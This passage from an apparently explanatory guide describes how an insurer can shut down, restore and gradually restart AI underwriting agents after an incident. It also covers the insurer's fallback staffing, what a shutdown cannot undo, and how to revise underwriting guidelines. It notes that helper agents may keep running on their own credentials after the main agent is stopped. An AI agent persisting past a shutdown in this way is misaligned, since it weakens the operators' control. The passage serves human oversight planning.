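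2. **Halt subordinate agents.** The insurer first stops the software that starts new copies, since it might otherwise replace each one that ends. It then stops every copy and helper on its list of running agents. A helper that is fetching an inspection report may have its own login and carry on after the binding agent has stopped. The draft's advice to give each agent an individual identifier makes such a list possible.
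3. **Hold unfinished actions.** Staff sort open cases into those the agents have not sent to the contract system, those the system has confirmed and those whose status is unknown. They look up each unknown case before they send anything again, because a repeated request could create a second contract.
4. **Move work to people.** The insurer receives about 48 applications a day. At 40 minutes each, they take 32 hours, which requires six underwriters with six review hours a day. In normal operation, the 14 or so daily referrals need only two. If no one else can help, those two can handle 18 applications and should start with customers whose present cover ends soonest.
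5. **Restore a known state.** Staff copy the records for the investigation, and then return to the model, agents' memories and pricing estimates of the Sunday before the change. A copy from Wednesday morning would be too recent, because the pricing agent has already learned from quotes based on wrong roof years.
6. **Correct affected contracts.** Underwriters compare the 60 accepted files with the original forms. Suppose three buildings have old roofs that nobody has inspected. The insurer sends surveyors and, if a roof is bad, may ask the owner for repairs. Whether it can change or end the contract depends on the contract's terms and the law.
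7. **Notify those concerned.** These may include customers, brokers, the supervisor, the supplier and the reinsurer that covers part of the insurer's losses. Some reporting deadlines run from discovery, so the insurer may have to send a first notice before it knows the cause. The draft also encourages firms to share information about incidents and near misses through secure industry groups.

Any duty underwriter should be able to take the first step in stopping the system without asking a manager. An unnecessary one-hour stop would delay a few quotes, but waiting for permission could let dozens of bad contracts through. Restarting should require someone more senior.

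The manual process may fail if underwriters are out of practice. According to DIGIT, the board counts loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. Underwriters who see only referrals may forget how to price an ordinary shop. Once a quarter, the insurer could have them handle a full day's applications without the agents, which can also serve as a rehearsal of the shutdown. The draft describes using tests and tabletop exercises to find out whether a firm can keep disruption to critical operations within an agreed tolerance. For the insurer, that tolerance might be two days without a new quote.

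### What stopping cannot reverse

Restoring the software does not undo the effects its agents have already had outside the system. If a storm destroys one of the three old roofs on Wednesday afternoon, the insurer will probably have to pay, because the mistake was its own. It may have no remedy for an owner whose application it wrongly declined on Monday and whose uninsured workshop burned down on Tuesday. Payments may be recoverable only if the recipient cooperates, and nobody can make a stranger forget personal data that an agent has sent them.

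The insurer also cannot undo how others may have reacted to two days of unusually low quotes. A competitor's pricing agent could have learned from them, and a broker may have moved a whole group of customers.

A shutdown plan limits how many harmful actions follow the first, but the insurer has to prevent an intolerable action beforehand, through an action check or a person's approval. Whether an action can be reversed should therefore be one of the triggers for approval.

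### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart grows with the manual queue, so the insurer should write its conditions before an incident. It could require all of the following:

- An investigation has found the cause, or the insurer has removed the powers through which the unexplained fault did harm.
- The repaired system handles the original case correctly in repeated runs and passes the whole-system retest.
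- Staff have identified every contract the fault could have affected, even if they have not yet corrected them all.
- The insurer has issued new credentials to the agents and tested that it can revoke them.
- A senior underwriter and a validator who did not build the repair have both signed the decision.

The restart should also be gradual. For the first few days, the six underwriters from the manual process can stay and check each acceptance against the original documents before approving it. At 29 acceptances a day, they will have checked 100 in about three and a half days. If none of the 100 contains a breach, the upper 95% bound on the breach rate is about 3%, so this stage can reveal frequent breaches but not rare ones. The insurer can then let the agent accept buildings up to $1 million without approval, and raise the limit to $5 million after a larger audit.

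The board's draft recommends setting performance-based triggers for moving between forms of oversight. Those triggers should both tighten and relax oversight. One confirmed breach of a hard limit could return the binding agent to approval of every case, and a set number of clean audits could restore its autonomy.

### Changing the guideline after an incident

An incident can occur even when the guideline is sound. In the case of the copied renovation dates, the rule on old roofs was sensible, but the system applied it to a false year. Lowering the limit from 20 years to 15 would not have helped, since a 30-year-old roof recorded as new would pass under either limit.

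The guideline needs changing if the agents followed it and still did something the insurer would not accept. The rule that required an inspection but not a good result had such a gap, as did the list of excluded trades that omitted electric bicycle repair. An expensive claim alone is a weaker reason to change the guideline, because some sound buildings burn down. Managers who have just paid for a large fire may tighten a rule that had nothing to do with it.

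If the head of underwriting needs to act at once, they can issue a temporary rule that refers all similar cases and expires after, say, 90 days unless someone renews it. For a permanent change, the owner writes down which past decisions the new wording would alter and tests that wording on last year's applications. A second person should approve the change. The insurer should update the action check, the agents' prompts and the underwriters' instructions on the same day, because otherwise an agent may keep proposing actions that the check now forbids.

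The test should include the reviewers' workload. Suppose the insurer proposes to refer every workshop that charges lithium batteries, and a replay shows 900 additional referrals a year. That is 3.6 a working day, or 2.4 hours at 40 minutes each. The two underwriters already spend 9.6 of their 12 daily review hours on existing referrals, so the new rule would fill the rest. The insurer would have to add a reviewer or drop a less useful trigger before adopting the rule.
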